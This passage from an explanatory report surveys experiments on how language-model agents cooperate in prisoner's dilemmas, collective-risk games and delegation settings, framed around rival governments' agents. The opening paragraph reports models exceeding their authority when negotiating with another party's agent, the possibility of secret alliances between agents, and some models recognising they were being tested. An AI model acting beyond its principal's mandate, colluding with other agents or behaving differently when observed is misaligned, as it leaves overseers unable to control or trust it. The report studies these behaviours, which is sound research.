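This is direct evidence that language models sometimes exceed their authority while dealing with another person's agent. It is weak evidence for secret alliances, because the agents made the offers while pursuing what their own employees wanted, and those employees were colleagues rather than rivals. Taraz and colleagues used a single scenario and do not claim that their rates apply elsewhere. Some models also showed signs of recognising that they were being tested.

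Taraz and colleagues note that in the largest real-world incidents of unsanctioned behaviour by AI agents in 2026, the agents already had an adversarial task, such as a cyber evaluation. Those incidents therefore provide little evidence about whether agents with ordinary tasks would form alliances with agents that serve rival principals.

### Do models respond to incentives?

Experiments with simple games, which make it easier to compare a model's choices with those of a rational agent, have found large differences between models. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) tested 25 models on a ten-round prisoner's dilemma. Their rates of cooperation ranged from 1.5 to 71.5 per cent. Anthropic's models all fell between 69 and 72 per cent, while Google's ranged from 8 to 57 per cent. A government's choice of supplier may therefore affect how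 cooperative its agent is.

Models can respond to how long a game is likely to last. In tournaments that Payne and a colleague ran for *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025), defection did well when each round had a 75 per cent chance of being the last. That would make the discount factor at most 0.25, well below the 0.5 needed to sustain restraint with the payoffs in the table. The models' behaviour fits the theory here, but they may have learned the right answer from their training data, because the repeated prisoner's dilemma is one of the most discussed games in economics.

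In *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026), people cooperated 56 per cent of the time with a fixed partner but only 29 per cent of the time when their partners kept changing. The theory of repeated games predicts this difference. Most of the language models cooperated more than people did, and did not cooperate less when their partners changed. One version of Qwen cooperated in every round under both conditions.

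In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) ran 3,950 games with five models to look more closely at whether models adjust to the stakes. Each of six players starts with 40 units and contributes 0, 2 or 4 of them in each of ten rounds towards a common target of 120. If the group meets the target, the players keep what they have left. If not, they lose all of it with probability p. An equal share of the target is 20 units per player, which leaves each with 20. If nobody contributes, each keeps 40 × (1 − p) on average, so reaching the target is worthwhile for the group only when p is above one half.

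Four of the five models paid about an equal share at every level of risk above zero. Four also paid when there was no risk, although this could only lose them money and helped nobody. The original prompt gave players no goal, so the researchers also tried a neutrally worded version that told each model to care only about its own final payoff. The table shows the average amount each player paid.

| Model | No risk, original prompt | No risk, goal stated | 10% risk, goal stated | 90% risk, goal stated |
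|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude Haiku 4.5** | 20.9 | 0.3 | 19.8 | 20.2 |
| **Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite** | 20.0 | 1.4 | 20.2 | 20.0 |
| **GPT-5.6 Luna** | 0.0 | 0.2 | 7.7 | 20.1 |
| **Qwen3-235B** | 18.0 | 4.8 | 6.4 | 10.1 |
| **Grok 4.20** | 37.4 | 36.7 | 36.7 | 38.7 |

Once they had a clear goal, most models stopped paying when there was no risk. But only GPT-5.6 Luna paid little at low risk and a full share at high risk. Claude and Gemini paid as much to avoid a 10 per cent risk as a 90 per cent one. Very strong risk aversion could explain that, but not why some models kept paying after the outcome was settled.

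Three of the models could usually identify which strategy had the higher payoff when the researchers asked in a separate conversation, yet their play barely changed with the risk. A's government would therefore learn little about its agent by asking the agent how it would handle a crisis. The government would have to watch the agent act while the stakes and the other side's behaviour varied.

Tests in which a model plays only its own copies can also mislead. In the games Huynh and colleagues ran under the original prompt, all-Gemini groups always reached the target. When Qwen took one of the six places, the groups succeeded in only 11 of 30 games, because Qwen usually contributed nothing in the last round and the others had left no margin for a missed contribution. A and B would need to test their agents against models from other developers, including ones that stop cooperating near the end.

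### Copies and readable programs

Language models can also write the kind of programs that program equilibrium requires. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025), the models wrote programs that analysed the opposing code and adapted their strategy to it, so agents could use the method without human programmers, at least when the programs are short. Writing such programs does not make the language model itself readable.

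The evidence on whether models cooperate with similar agents is mixed. Kundu and colleagues told nine models how similar the other player was, on a scale from 0 to 100 per cent, and had them play one round of the prisoner's dilemma. Without this information, every model except the older GPT-4o defected almost every time. With it, six of the nine went from always defecting at 0 per cent to always cooperating at 100 per cent, and most of them reached full cooperation between 60 and 80 per cent. GPT-5.4 mini defected whatever the score. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most often at 80 per cent and never at 100 per cent.

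Gemini and Claude trusted the score too readily, cooperating even when the prompt said it was based on random coin tosses or die rolls. DeepSeek and Gemma mostly recognised such scores as meaningless, but when the score was 100 per cent, DeepSeek still cooperated in about 25 per cent of cases and Gemma in about 67 per cent. A rival could exploit this by falsely claiming to be similar, which is another reason for A and B to accept a score only from an inspector they both trust.

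Knowing that the other player is a copy does not always lead to more cooperation either. In *The AI in the Mirror* (2025), researchers told models that they were playing against themselves in a repeated game about contributing to a common fund. This made most models contribute less if their prompt asked them to put the common good first, and more if it asked them to be selfish.

Binding agreements seem to work better than repeated play. *CoopEval* (2026) tested language models with repeated play, reputation, mediators and contracts. The models proposed the mediators and contracts themselves and voted on them. According to a rough comparison by Kundu and colleagues, contracts produced the highest payoffs, followed by mediators, reputation and repeated play. But the experiment enforced the contracts automatically, and rival governments have no such enforcer.

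### People who delegate to machines

Governments would also behave differently once they had handed decisions to an agent. *Delegation to autonomous agents promotes cooperation in collective-risk dilemmas* (Domingos, Terrucha and colleagues, 2021) used the same game as Huynh and colleagues, with a 90 per cent risk of losing everything. Participants, most of them students, chose one of five simple programs to play for them and could not change it during the game. Three of the programs each paid a fixed amount every round. The fourth paid only when the others had paid enough in the previous round, and the fifth only when they had paid no more than enough.

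Of the 15 groups that delegated, 13 reached the target, compared with 8 of 12 groups of people who played for themselves. In another version, participants set their program's rules themselves, and 7 of 8 groups succeeded. Domingos and colleagues suggest that choosing in advance made people think about the long-term result and worry less about betrayal. The samples are small, though. If delegation had no effect, a difference in its favour at least as large as the one between 13 of 15 and 8 of 12 would still occur by chance about one time in five.

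The experiment offers some support for agreeing on mandates before a crisis, when officials can think about the whole course of events. But the participants faced a common danger rather than a rival who could gain a lasting lead. Their programs also followed fixed rules, and a government could not count on a language model to follow its instructions so exactly. Unlike the participants, a government could also change its agent at any time.

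Most participants said they would rather play for themselves next time, even though the groups that delegated had done better. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* suggests that this may be because the gains were very unequal. A government might also want to take back control if its agent had accepted a poor share of the gains from an agreement.

People also tended to blame the programs for failure. In a third version, three people and three programs played together without knowing which players were human, and the higher success rate disappeared. In the groups that failed, 80 per cent of the people believed that the humans had contributed more, although the programs had contributed slightly more. Officials explaining why an arrangement between A and B broke down may similarly suspect the other side's agent first, even when the records show that it complied.
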